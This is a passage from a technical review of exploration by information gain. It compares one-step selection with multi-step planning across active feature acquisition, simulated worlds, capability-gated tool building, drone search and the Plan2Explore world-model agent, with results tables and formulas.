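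The guarantee covers sets chosen in advance, but in exploration the choice of each query usually depends on earlier results. In 2011, Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to queries chosen one at a time, as Hassoon and Dredze (2026) describe in *Capability-Gated Planning*. The extension requires every query to be available throughout. It also requires adaptive submodularity, meaning that a query's expected benefit, given the observations so far, never increases as observations accumulate.

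Information gain can violate adaptive submodularity even when it is submodular on average. At the corridor bench, for example, a reading that contradicts the leading answer raises the expected gain of the next probe. The one-step rule then loses its guarantee, but it may still do well, and with a single probe it makes the same choice as planning. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) cites a 2015 result by Chen and colleagues that one-step choice is arbitrarily worse than planning for some data distributions.

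### Answers that point to other questions

Medical testing can have the same structure as the fuel gauge. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) reviews programs that choose which measurements to take on a single case, such as tests on a patient, and then predict a label. It describes an indicator that reveals which of many other measurements matters for that case. An adaptive program needs only the indicator and the measurement it identifies, whereas a fixed selection would have to include the indicator and all the others.

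The one-step rule assigns the indicator a value of zero because the indicator alone reveals nothing about the label. How much this harms performance depends on what other queries are available. Suppose there are eight tests, one of which matches the diagnosis exactly while the other seven are coin tosses. Each test has an expected gain of 0.011 bits, so the rule starts with one of them. The expected gain from the indicator then rises from zero to 0.114 bits, because it may show that the test already done was the right one, and the rule selects it next. The rule takes 2.9 queries on average, while a planner takes 2. The rule recovers here because its first choice happened to give the indicator some immediate value.

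Aronsson and Chehreghani compared a method that plans over the whole sequence of measurements with three one-step methods on 12 datasets. They scored each method by the normalized area under its curve of predictive performance against cost. With a fixed budget for each case, planning made a large difference on the four synthetic datasets, which were designed to include measurements with delayed value. The planning method averaged 0.667 on these, and the one-step methods averaged between 0.436 and 0.480. The difference was small on the eight real datasets, where the planning method averaged 0.689 and the one-step methods between 0.671 and 0.686.

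The real datasets had some delayed value. On two medical datasets, the planning method used screening measurements with no immediate predictive value to choose later tests, and it balanced cost and performance better than the one-step methods did. The margin was modest because several other measurements were useful on their own.

### Worlds in which position limits the questions

A robot can test an action only where it stands. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, call this restriction embodiment and measured its effect on one-step selection. Their simulated agents moved between the states of small worlds and had to learn how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. They built 200 worlds of each of three kinds:

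- *Dense worlds* have 10 states and four actions, with transition probabilities drawn at random from all possible ones. An action can lead almost anywhere.
- *1-2-3 worlds* have 10 states and three actions. One action leads to a single target for certain, another to either of two targets with equal probability, and the last to any of three.
- *Mazes* have 36 rooms in a 6-by-6 grid, and four actions that move the agent north, south, east or west with some noise. Thirty transporters in the walls send the agent to one particular room, which acts like the bottom of a gravity well.

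Little and Sommer used missing information as their measure of learning. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true transition probabilities and the agent's estimates, summed over every pair of state and action. The agents scored an action by the expected fall in this total. The score differs slightly from the expected information gain $g$ because it tracks the predicted next state and not the belief about the underlying probabilities. For the untouched coin, it is 0.057 nats, compared with 0.193 for $g$. Like $g$, it falls on average with repeated observations, so it favors neglected actions in much the same way.

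One agent, which served as an upper bound, could jump to any state before each action, so it could sample any state-action pair at any time. Greedy choice is optimal for this agent because each pair is a separate sampling problem with diminishing returns. An ordinary greedy agent used the same score and selection rule but could choose only among the actions in its current state, so any difference between the two comes from embodiment.

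Little and Sommer turned this difference into an embodiment index, the relative difference between the areas under the two agents' curves of missing information over time. An index of zero means that confinement did not slow learning overall. The index averaged 2.59 for mazes, so the area for the confined agent was about 3.6 times as large as for the unconfined one.

| World | Embodiment index | Greedy choice compared with random action | Benefit of planning |
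|---|---|---|---|
| Dense worlds | 0.02 | No significant improvement | Almost no room for any |
| 1-2-3 worlds | 1.27 | Significantly better | Moderate |
| Mazes | 2.59 | No significant improvement | Largest |

Greedy choice did no better than random action in either dense worlds or mazes, but for opposite reasons. In dense worlds, an agent acting at random already learned about as fast as the agent that could jump. In mazes, there was much to gain, but only in rooms that the greedy agent had no immediate reason to approach. Comparing the one-step rule only with random action would therefore not have shown that planning was unnecessary in dense worlds but badly needed in mazes.

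The planning agent used value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, over ten steps with a discount factor of 0.95. Like the planner of Sun and colleagues, it used a frozen belief and its own learned model of the world. To test how much errors in that model mattered, Little and Sommer gave an otherwise identical planner the true transition probabilities. This helped only in mazes, and the improvement was much smaller than the improvement from greedy choice to planning. The result partly answers the doubt about Loxley and Sommer's planner, which simulated outcomes in the true environment. At least in these small worlds, an agent gets most of the benefit of planning even when it relies on what it has learned so far.

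Little and Sommer then looked for features of a world that predict how much embodiment hinders an agent. The index correlated strongly with how unevenly an agent acting at random spreads its time over the states. A designer can measure that unevenness without building a planner, by running a random policy for a long time, recording how often it visits each state, and comparing the entropy of those frequencies with the entropy of equal visits. If the random policy spends most of its time in a few states, many queries are hard to reach.

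Planning also needs actions with lasting effects. Little and Sommer measured control by the mutual information between a random action and the state some steps later. In dense worlds this dropped off almost immediately, so a planner could not control later states. In 1-2-3 worlds it lasted a few steps, and in mazes much longer. A world where an agent's position limits which queries it can make, but its actions have no lasting effect, would be hard to explore, and planning would not help.

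The distance between states was a poor guide to how far ahead the agent needed to plan. In most mazes, the shortest journey between two rooms averaged more than ten steps, yet ten-step planning worked well. Little and Sommer suggest that highly informative states tend to lie close together, so heading for a near one brings the agent closer to others. They put more weight on a second explanation, which is that noisy movement gives the agent some chance of reaching a distant state within ten steps, so a planner can head for that state even if the expected journey is much longer.

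### Other learning scores and other explorers

Little and Sommer also tested planning with two learning scores from psychology: the expected change in the probability of the most likely outcome, and the expected total change in all the predicted probabilities. Agents that planned with either score learned significantly faster than agents that acted randomly in mazes and 1-2-3 worlds, although planning with information gain was best overall. These learning curves compare planned agents with random ones, not with greedy agents that use the same score, so they don't isolate how much planning contributed for each score.

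Little and Sommer also tested Q-learning with the information gained from past observations as its reward. This method, which never left its starting group of states in the 2011 experiment, generally did worse than random action, learning slowly at first and catching up later. Storck and colleagues saw the same pattern in 1995.

Simple rules based on counting did not match planning either. Always taking the action least used in the current state did no better than random action in any of the three worlds. Steering toward the least visited states helped in mazes but still did much worse than planning, and in the other two worlds it did worse than random action.

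Little and Sommer also tested each agent at intervals on navigation and reward-collecting tasks, using the model it had learned so far. The planner that used information gain was the only explorer always among the best on both kinds of task. Its advantage was therefore not just a result of scoring agents by the quantity it was designed to reduce.

### Capabilities that the system must build first

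Some questions can't be asked until the actions that make them possible are complete, a problem Hassoon and Dredze call capability gating. For example, building a microscope reveals nothing about a cell until somebody uses it, whereas every step in a maze at least brings the agent somewhere new.

Their example begins with a hidden bit, equally likely to be zero or one. The task is to become confident of its value at the lowest expected cost. For a planner with lookahead depth $d$, there are three kinds of action:

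- a direct probe, which costs 1, is always available, and is right with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$, where $\lambda$ is the signal strength
- a chain of $d+1$ builds, each of which costs $c_b$, requires the build before it, and reveals nothing about the bit
- a precise probe, which costs 1, reveals the bit exactly, and becomes available only after the last build

Hassoon and Dredze consider all planners that score an action only by its cost and the observations that could follow within $d$ steps, where the planner may choose again after each observation. They assume that the planner ranks an action that yields some information above one that yields none. One-step selection belongs to this class, with $d=1$.

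Their central lemma compares the first build with a fictitious action that has the same cost and does nothing. In both cases the precise probe lies beyond the planner's window of $d$ steps, so the same observations can follow within the window and the planner must give both actions the same score. The direct probe reveals a little, so the planner ranks it higher. The chain is as long after the direct probe as before, so the planner makes the same choice again and never starts to build.

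The lemma's treatment of the last step in this argument is incomplete when $d > 1$, because a planner could follow the build with ordinary probes and still gain information within the window. The ranking still holds for a planner that maximizes total information over the window, because $d$ probes reveal more than one build and $d-1$ probes.

Hassoon and Dredze use the lemma to prove their theorem: for every lookahead depth $d$ and every factor $\rho$, there is a version of the example in which every planner of the class incurs at least $\rho$ times the lowest possible cost. The depth is fixed first, and an adversary then chooses a chain that exceeds it, so the theorem does not give a single problem on which every depth fails. A planner that looks $d+2$ steps ahead can solve the problem designed against depth $d$.

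A long chain alone does not make the factor large. The direct probe must also be weak, because the planner has to reach its target confidence with that probe alone. Wald's approximation gives the expected number of probes needed for a confidence of $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\approx\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{\lambda\,\ln\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}}$$

The numerator is the average evidence at stopping, in log-odds, after allowing for the runs that end on the wrong answer. The denominator is the average evidence one probe adds for the truth. For a weak signal the denominator is close to $2\lambda^2$, so halving the signal strength quadruples the number of probes.

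If a probe is right 55 percent of the time, then $\lambda=0.1$. For a target of 99 percent confidence, the numerator is 4.50 and the denominator is 0.0201, so a one-step planner needs about 224 probes. If the alternative is four builds followed by one precise probe, it takes five actions, and the one-step planner uses about 45 times as many. A planner that looks five actions ahead finds the precise probe and therefore builds.

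The next table varies the quality of the direct probe and keeps the cost of the alternative at 5. It uses exact averages, which slightly exceed Wald's approximation because one answer's lead over the other must be a whole number.

| Chance that a probe is right | Lead needed for 99 percent confidence | Average number of probes | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 23 | 225 | Build |
| 60 percent | 12 | 59 | Build |
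| 75 percent | 5 | 10 | Build |
| 90 percent | 3 | 3.7 | Probe |

A designer who finds a gate in a problem should therefore estimate how much effort it would take to answer the question without passing through the gate. If existing instruments can answer the question with little effort, the one-step rule chooses correctly, even though it cannot assign any value to building a new one.

More probing does not always help, even eventually. In a variation on the example, an unknown second bit may invert everything that the direct probe reports, like the wiring of the fuel gauge. Repeated probes then identify only the combination of the two bits, so confidence in the target stops rising before it reaches the required level. A one-step planner never reaches its goal, provided it does not choose to build when every option looks equally worthless. Hassoon and Dredze state this condition because a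 planner that broke ties in favor of building could complete the chain by accident.

Adding random actions to the one-step rule works in the original example because completed builds are permanent, so occasional random choices eventually finish the chain. Hassoon and Dredze make this less effective by adding decoys, which take as much to complete as the true builds but unlock nothing useful. With enough decoys, a random choice almost never selects the build that matters.

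### Tests of capability gating

Hassoon and Dredze tested these ideas on simulated logic circuits. Observing a circuit's output took few resources but revealed little about the inner part in question, and measuring that part itself required a chain of tools. They compared information-based selectors with their own planner, CG-Plan, which estimates the resources needed to finish the task. It adds up the resources needed to build the missing tools and then gather the remaining evidence, compares the total with that of the direct route, which builds no tools, and chooses the route with the lower total.

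With a signal strength of 0.02, a budget of 30 units, and two tools that each took 3 units to build, CG-Plan reached the confidence target in all 100 circuits, using 9.2 units on average. One-step selection built no tools, used its whole budget on probes, and did not reach the target in any circuit.

The gap between one-step selection and CG-Plan depended on signal strength, as the theory predicts. One-step selection succeeded in 12 percent of circuits at a signal strength of 0.03, 41 percent at 0.04, 84 percent at 0.06 and all of them at 0.08. Where it succeeded, it used fewer resources than CG-Plan, which sometimes built unnecessary tools. The percentages are imprecise because estimates of information gain were nearly tied in this range. A run with fewer samples per estimate gave 3 percent at 0.03 and 50 percent at 0.04.

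Another test varied the lookahead from one to five steps and the chain from one tool to four. In every circuit tested, the planner reached the goal exactly when its lookahead exceeded the number of tools. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the boundary follows from the planner's program. Hassoon and Dredze programmed it to build only when the precise measurement lay within its lookahead, and to follow the one-step rule otherwise. They justify this shortcut by arguing that an exhaustive search would make the same decision with more computation. With 11 possible actions, exhaustive search examined 135 possibilities per decision at depth two, 1,571 at depth three and 18,661 at depth four.

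Random exploration did poorly, as expected. With a signal strength of 0.02, a selector that acted at random 10 percent of the time reached the goal, mostly by probing, but used 11 to 19 times as much of the budget as CG-Plan. With a signal strength of 0.005, it failed in every run, even with a budget of 300. In the runs with 64 decoys, it built 24 tools on average, most of them useless.

A planner can look far ahead without searching every possible future. Hassoon and Dredze also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures and concentrates on promising ones. It found the tools with 300 simulated futures per decision in the standard problem and needed 3,000 when the chain had five tools. With 10,000, it matched CG-Plan's cost almost exactly on a hard problem. Both methods started with a correct map of which tool unlocks what. Real laboratories often lack such a map, and Hassoon and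 Dredze describe learning one as a major prerequisite for using the method outside constructed tests.

The paper also acknowledges that its examples are adversarial and do not show that deep chains of prerequisites are common in real science, a question it leaves to historical studies of how known results became reachable. The proof assumes that building an instrument reveals nothing about the question, but in practice building one often teaches something. The theorem also does not automatically cover a language model that scores experiments by judgment, because such a model may score new tools highly for reasons other than the observations it predicts within a fixed window.

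### A case in which the shorter horizon did better

Limited lookahead can also be harmless. Moon, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *IA-TIGRIS*, planned flights for a camera drone that had to locate objects on a map. The drone held a probability for each square and tried to reduce the total entropy within 15,000 meters of flight. One version planned over the entire remaining distance, and another planned at most 5,000 meters ahead.

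On a map with four separate clusters of uncertainty, the short-horizon version used most of its budget on the first two and never reached the last. The long-horizon version divided its budget among all four and gained more information. On a map where the uncertain areas overlapped and were densest near the start, the short-horizon version did slightly better. It concentrated on the dense area nearby, while the long-horizon version left part of that area unsearched and flew farther out.

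Each version flew only once on each of two maps, so the results show what can happen but are too few to estimate the size of the effect. An exact planner with a correct model would never do worse on average by considering its whole budget, because it could always choose the path that the shorter horizon would have produced. But this planner had only ten seconds to search an enormous set of paths, and it used an optimistic guess at each observation instead of averaging over the possibilities. When nearby gains are a good guide to later ones, a longer horizon makes the search much larger but offers little improvement.

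In larger tests over 100 random maps, full-budget planning reduced entropy by 25.4 percent and a greedy planner by 18.0 percent, though the greedy planner was ahead early in the flights. The gap narrowed as the uncertainty became more evenly spread. A very long plan could do worse than greedy choice. When the drone planned a single path at the start and never revised it, raising the budget from 30,000 to 60,000 meters left the entropy reduction at 27.8 percent, while the greedy planner's reduction rose from 30.0 to 49.4 percent. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the planning time, which was too short to build a good path of that length.

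The greedy planner in these tests was also less confined than the one-step rule in a maze. It flew to whichever square on the map had the best ratio of gain to distance. Because a whole flight counted as one action, every query was available at any time, though farther squares took longer flights. On the standard budget, it did slightly better than a Monte Carlo tree search that built its paths from short moves. A designer can sometimes make the one-step rule work in the same way, by combining several steps into one action. If picking up the key, opening the box and flipping a new coin count as one action, that action has a positive expected gain and the rule can choose it.

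## How Plan2Explore plans exploration inside a learned model

Every planner described so far stored its uncertainty compactly, such as in a table of counts or as a probability for each square of a map. A robot that learns from camera images has no similarly compact way to store uncertainty, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent built for this situation.

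Plan2Explore works in two phases. In the first, it explores a simulated environment without any task and trains a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. In the second, a designer supplies a reward function, and a new policy learns the task by practicing inside the world model. The planning method comes from Dreamer, an agent that normally plans for task rewards (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*). For the first phase, Sekar and colleagues replaced those rewards with a measure of the world model's uncertainty.

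### The exploration loop

The agent starts with a few episodes of random actions and then repeats these steps:

1. *Encode the images.* A neural network compresses each image of 64 by 64 pixels into 1,024 numbers, called its features.
2. *Train the world model.* A recurrent network, trained together with the encoder, keeps a compact state that summarizes the images and actions so far. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action, without seeing the next image.
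3. *Train five one-step predictors.* Each is a small network that takes the same state and action and predicts the features of the next image. The five start from different random weights and see the data in different orders.
4. *Use their variance as the reward.* Where the data are plentiful, the five predictions converge. Where the data are sparse, they differ, and the reward is high.
5. *Train an actor and a value function on imagined trajectories.* Starting from stored states, the world model simulates 15 steps while the actor chooses the actions. The value function learns to estimate the total discounted disagreement still to come, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise this estimate.
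6. *Act.* The actor controls the robot for one episode, and the program adds the new images and actions to the stored data.

The world model, the predictors and the value function are all neural networks, so the program can calculate how a small change in each imagined action would change the estimated total. It uses this to adjust the actor toward actions that raise the total, instead of searching through sequences of actions. During the real episode, the actor chooses an action directly from the current state without simulating anything.

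Plan2Explore is a frozen-belief planner. Its predictors stay fixed while the actor trains, so an imagined visit to a state does not reduce their disagreement there.

Sekar and colleagues contrast this loop with exploration methods that have no world model and reward a policy for novelty it has already encountered. Under those methods, the policy learns to return to places that are no longer new. Plan2Explore can reward its actor for reaching states that it has visited only in the world model's predictions, if those predictions are good enough.

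### From information gain to disagreement

To justify the reward, Sekar and colleagues start from the rearranged formula for information gain that Houlsby and colleagues used, which subtracts the expected noise from the total uncertainty about an outcome. Here the outcome is $h_{t+1}$, the features of the next image, and the unknown is $w$, the parameters of the best predictor. Sekar and colleagues then make three substitutions. Five equally weighted networks stand for the belief about $w$. Each network predicts a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, which makes the subtracted noise term a constant. All that remains is the entropy of a mixture of five normal distributions. This has no closed formula, so they replace it with the variance of the five means:

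$$D(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,\qquad K=5$$

The Plan2Explore paper justifies the last substitution by arguing that the entropy is highest when the means are far apart. A short calculation shows that if the predictions differ by much less than the noise, the information gain is approximately $V/(2\sigma^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the means summed over all features. Disagreement is then approximately proportional to the information gain.

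When the predictions differ by much more than the noise, their variance no longer tracks the information gain. Suppose there are only two predictors, with means ten standard deviations of noise apart. A single observation is enough to tell which one is right, and the gain is almost exactly $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. At twenty standard deviations the gain is the same, but the variance is four times as large. This mismatch matters more to a planner than to the one-step rule, which needs only the ranking of the actions. A planner adds up the rewards, so one transition at twenty standard deviations counts as much as four at ten.

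Training the predictors by squared error assumes, by convention, a noise variance of 1 everywhere, but the information in an observation depends on the real noise. If outcomes in one place have three times the standard deviation of outcomes elsewhere, the same disagreement there represents a ninth as much information. Sekar and colleagues note that the method still measures what the agent can learn about the average outcome. Disagreement also eventually fades in random places, unlike a reward for prediction error, because the five predictors converge on the same average.

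Treating five networks as a belief is the loosest of the three assumptions. With a true belief over five candidates, Bayes' rule would shift the weights, and exploration could yield at most $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, of information in total. Plan2Explore instead retrains all five networks on the new data, so the spread of their predictions indicates how much the training has left undetermined. If all five made the same wrong prediction about an unvisited state, the reward for going there would be zero.

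Sekar and colleagues made some practical choices without a derivation. They multiplied the disagreement by 10,000 because this improved performance in some environments. They also tried having the predictors forecast parts of the world model's state before settling on image features, and they suggest the features may have worked better because predicting so many numbers requires larger networks.

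### The printed formula and the trained policy

Sekar and colleagues give this formula for the agent's best action, where $I$ is the information gain from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t} I(h_{t+1};w\mid s_t,a_t)$$

This is one-step selection. Their text introduces it as a way to maximize the information in a whole trajectory, but the formula includes only the next image. The policy they trained maximizes a discounted sum:

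$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,D(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

In their general-audience article *Plan2Explore*, Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak (2020) describe the actions as maximizing the expected novelty of the entire future sequence. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, reuse the reward and write its value as a discounted sum. Implementing the printed formula literally would produce a different agent, one that ignores everything after the next image.

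Sekar and colleagues kept Dreamer's settings except where they state otherwise. For Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues used imagined trajectories of 15 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent applies each action for two simulator steps, so 15 imagined steps cover 30 simulator steps, and an episode of 1,000 simulator steps contains 500 decisions.

The agent's horizon extends beyond 15 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain 15 decisions away counts 86 percent as much as an immediate one, and a gain 100 decisions away counts 37 percent as much. If disagreement were equally high everywhere, the first 15 decisions would contribute only 14 percent of the discounted total. The agent can account for the rest only through its value function.

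Dreamer combines the two sources in a single estimate. For each number of steps $k$ up to 15, it adds $k$ imagined rewards to the value function's estimate for everything afterwards:

$$V^{k}(s_t)=\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{n}D(s_{t+n},a_{t+n})+\gamma^{k}v(s_{t+k})$$

It then takes a weighted average of these estimates, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each additional step. The remaining weight, about 49 percent at the start of a trajectory, goes to the 15-step estimate. Estimates with a small $k$ depend mostly on the value function, and those with a large $k$ depend more on the world model's predictions.

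Hafner and colleagues tested how much the value function contributes on tasks with ordinary rewards. They varied the imagination length and compared Dreamer with an actor trained without a value function and with PlaNet, an earlier agent that searches for an action sequence at each step. Dreamer, which uses a value function, performed well even when the imagined trajectories were short, while the two agents without one were shortsighted and succeeded only on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as walking. At an imagination length of 20, Dreamer did better than both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

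### Results from 2020

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as making a cheetah run or swinging a pendulum upright. A perfect score on a task is about 1,000. The agents saw only images, and each experiment used three random seeds. The comparison had five other agents:

- *Planned curiosity* has the same planner but uses the world model's prediction error as its reward. Nobody can compute the error of a prediction about an imagined future, so a separate network learns to forecast it.
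- *MAX*, short for Model-based Active Exploration, uses a different measure of the information in an ensemble. The original worked on low-dimensional states, and Sekar and colleagues adapted it to images.
- *Retrospective disagreement* is a one-step variant of Plan2Explore with the same reward.
- *Random* chooses its actions at random.
- *Dreamer* receives the task reward throughout, so it indicates what is possible with full information about the task.

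In the zero-shot test, the agents without task rewards explored for 3.5 million simulator steps, and a new policy then had to learn each task from the world model alone. In the adaptation test, they explored for 1 million steps and then practiced for 150,000 steps with the task reward. The table gives averages over the eight tasks on which all six agents took both tests.

| Agent | Adaptation | Zero-shot |
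|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 644 | 637 |
| Planned curiosity | 538 | 442 |
| One-step disagreement | 259 | 227 |
| MAX | 210 | 172 |
| Random | 155 | 218 |
| Dreamer, with task rewards | 700 | 702 |

Without planning, the disagreement reward was hardly better than random action in the zero-shot test. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as the zero-shot scores show:

| Task | Plan2Explore | One-step disagreement | Random |
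|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swingup | 793 | 1 | 17 |
| Cheetah run | 784 | 9 | 1 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 41 | 12 |
| Cartpole swingup, sparse reward | 603 | 181 | 95 |
| Reacher easy | 531 | 231 | 229 |
| Acrobot swingup | 280 | 111 | 107 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 539 | 766 |
| Cartpole swingup | 760 | 701 | 516 |

Differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain a gap of 784 against 9. The gap on cartpole swingup is too small to confirm or rule out with three seeds. In the adaptation test, the one-step variant got three quarters of its total score from two tasks, cartpole swingup (726) and walker walk (821). On the other six tasks, it averaged 87, while Plan2Explore averaged 576.

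These scores measure exploration indirectly, because a policy can learn to run inside the world model only if the stored data contain something like running. Rybkin and colleagues report that random actions never moved the simulated bodies far from their starting positions, whereas Plan2Explore made them jump, run and flip.

The choice of tasks favored planning, because Sekar and colleagues selected the eight for variety and included some that need a long planning horizon. They also ran Plan2Explore, planned curiosity and random action on 12 more tasks in the zero-shot test, where planned curiosity averaged 521, Plan2Explore 515 and random action 425. Over all 20 tasks, Plan2Explore scored highest of the three on ten, planned curiosity on six and random action on four. They did not run the one-step variant on the additional tasks, so the size of its disadvantage there is unknown.

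Sekar and colleagues describe Plan2Explore as almost matching Dreamer. This is fair for the eight tasks but less so for all 20, on which Plan2Explore averaged 564 and Dreamer 695. On quadruped walk, Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer 921. Dreamer is not a strict upper limit, since Plan2Explore beat it on hopper hop, and even random exploration beat it, 677 to 334, on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger.

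The choice of reward mattered as well as the horizon. In the adaptation test, replacing disagreement with prediction error reduced the average score by 106 points, and replacing planning with one-step choice reduced it by 385. But MAX, which used the same planner as Plan2Explore, scored below the one-step variant. On pendulum swingup, three agents that planned in the same way had zero-shot scores of 793 (Plan2Explore), 749 (MAX) and 57 (curiosity).

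In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar (2020) explains how the adapted MAX differed from the original. The adapted version measured disagreement among small one-step predictors, which had to learn their own variances, while the original used an ensemble of full dynamics models. The adapted version's low average is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

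Sekar also tried adding disagreement as a bonus to Dreamer's task reward. A weight of 0.01 helped on tasks where Dreamer struggled, such as hopper hop, but the overall improvement was small. Sekar suggests that most of these tasks may not be difficult exploration problems.

Another experiment tested whether data gathered for one task are enough for others. Sekar and colleagues had Dreamer collect data while it learned to run the cheetah forward, then trained policies in its world model for running backward and for flipping in both directions. Plan2Explore, which had explored without a task, did better on all three. Sekar and colleagues report in the paper that Dreamer failed even at running backward, but Sekar reports in the thesis that it could run in both directions and failed only at the flips.

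### What the one-step variant removes

"One-step variant" can refer to two designs, and anyone choosing a horizon needs to know which one it means. The first looks one step ahead but uses a value function to estimate later gains, so it still pursues distant ones. The second drops that estimate and counts only the immediate disagreement.

In the paper, Sekar and colleagues call the variant a one-step planning agent and compare it to Q-learning. The comparison suggests that the variant keeps a value function, because Q-learning estimates all later rewards. Their published code suggests that it does not. The README's command for this variant sets the imagination length to 1 and switches off two settings named "action bootstrap" and "value bootstrap". Bootstrapping usually means adding a learned value estimate where a simulated trajectory ends.

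The README does not define these settings, so this interpretation is based on their names. The thesis supports it, because Sekar describes the variant as unable to plan for future novelty. The variant may still have a value network. Plan2Explore's code derives from Hafner's original Dreamer code, which has a separate switch for removing that network, and the variant's command does not include the switch. But with bootstrapping off, the network's estimates would no longer extend the horizon.

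The variant is therefore most likely one-step selection, the rule in the paper's printed formula. It would then resemble Q-learning only in that the program scores an action taken in a stored state.

If so, the comparison changed three things at once:

| | Plan2Explore | One-step variant |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead depth during training | 15 steps | 1 step |
| Gains after the imagined steps | Included, through the value function | Apparently ignored |
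| States on which the actor trains | Up to 15 steps beyond the stored data | At most one step beyond the stored data |

A shorter imagined trajectory also provides fewer states to learn from, so the variant might have failed because its actor had too little training. Sekar tested this by giving the variant's actor 5 times and 15 times as much training on stored data. Both versions still did far worse than Plan2Explore in the thesis's plots, though the thesis gives no numerical values for them.

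No agent in the comparison combined a one-step rollout with a value function, so the experiment cannot show whether rollout depth or the objective horizon caused the loss. Hafner and colleagues' tests with task rewards suggest that the objective horizon matters more, because Dreamer worked well with short rollouts as long as it had a value function. That result may not carry over completely to exploration. Unlike a fixed task reward, disagreement keeps falling wherever the agent has been, so the value function has to keep relearning its estimates.

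A long objective horizon also does not guarantee good exploration. In the thesis, Sekar compared Plan2Explore with agents that had no world model and learned by reinforcement learning from rewards for novelty they had already encountered. One agent was rewarded for disagreement and the other for prediction error, and each did worse than a planning agent with the same reward. This evidence is limited, since both comparisons used only the cheetah and the prediction-error comparison used a single seed. But it fits the poor results of the Q-learning agents that Sun and colleagues, and Little and Sommer, tested.

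None of these experiments interrupted an agent on its way to a distant state, so they do not test persistence directly.

### Later uses of the reward

Sekar and colleagues later pointed users of their code to a newer implementation built on DreamerV2, Dreamer's successor, which includes Plan2Explore as one option for exploration. The 2020 scores come from the original implementation and may differ from those of the newer one.

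PEG, a method by Hu and colleagues, also uses a value function trained on disagreement. It trains a robot to reach any state a user might later request. In the first half of each training episode, a goal-reaching policy tries to reach a commanded state. In the second half, an exploration policy trained on Plan2Explore's reward takes over. To choose the command, PEG simulates where the goal-reaching policy would end up and uses the value function to estimate the value of exploring from there. The best command may be a familiar state, or even a physically impossible one, if trying to reach it would leave the robot in a good position to explore. With this method, a simulated four-legged robot learned to cross a long maze and a simulated arm learned to stack three blocks.

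PEG therefore plans at two levels. It chooses a command by considering half an episode of travel, which may reveal little, and its value function estimates how much disagreement the robot can find after it arrives. In the ant maze, an episode lasts 500 steps, and the exploration policy takes over after 250.

*Learning to Plan Optimistically*, by Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, also combines an ensemble of learned models with a value function, but its agent has a task from the start. The agent explores where the long-term task reward is uncertain and might be high, and reduces uncertainty only where this could improve its performance.

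It is unclear how widely researchers used latent disagreement itself in 2025 and 2026. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) discusses Plan2Explore as earlier work but uses a different reward for its system, DySCOVER, which trains simulated robot arms to collect useful images. The reward combines the error in reconstructing an image with a single world model's error in predicting the next one. To avoid rewarding errors that never shrink, a second network learns how large the prediction error usually is in each situation, and the arm earns a reward only for errors above that level.

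After 10 million steps, reconstruction error on unseen images was 14.5 percent lower with this reward than with a reward for reconstruction error alone. Without the correction for the usual error, the improvement was 6.8 percent. Zarifis and colleagues did not test a disagreement reward, so their results do not show whether it handles unpredictable outcomes better or worse than this one. DySCOVER trains its policy on real trajectories and uses its world model only to compute the reward, so it does not plan in imagination as Plan2Explore does.

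## How to choose a horizon and correct the failures of planned exploration

Plan2Explore depends on a world model, an ensemble and a value function. Each can fail separately, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, longer imagined trajectories reduce the planner's dependence on an outdated value function but give the world model more steps in which to go wrong. A builder should therefore find out which part is failing before changing the horizon.

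### Counting the same novelty more than once

When a planner with a frozen belief overcounts repeated visits, its plans circle within one small area, and it predicts far more total information gain than the system then achieves. Errors in the world model can also inflate the prediction. To separate the two causes, a builder can score a path the system has actually taken, once with the belief held at its starting value and once with the belief updated after every step. Both scores use the same real path, so the gap between them measures the overcount.

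The remedy is to update the belief inside the plan. When beliefs and noise follow normal distributions, this takes one formula. If a quantity has variance $v$ under the current belief and each measurement has noise variance $\sigma^2$, then $k$ measurements yield

$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{kv}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats, while a frozen belief counts $k$ times the gain from one. For ten measurements with $v=\sigma^2$, the true gain is 1.20 nats and the frozen estimate is 3.47.

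The planner of Arbelaiz and colleagues applies the same principle to whole paths by simulating how each candidate sequence of inputs would change the belief. Its model combines 75 fixed nonlinear features with unknown weights, so the formula for the remaining uncertainty is exact, and the program needs random samples only to simulate where each sequence might lead. Even so, it simulates 140,000 paths before each real input, running 100 scenarios for each of 200 candidate sequences in each of seven search rounds.

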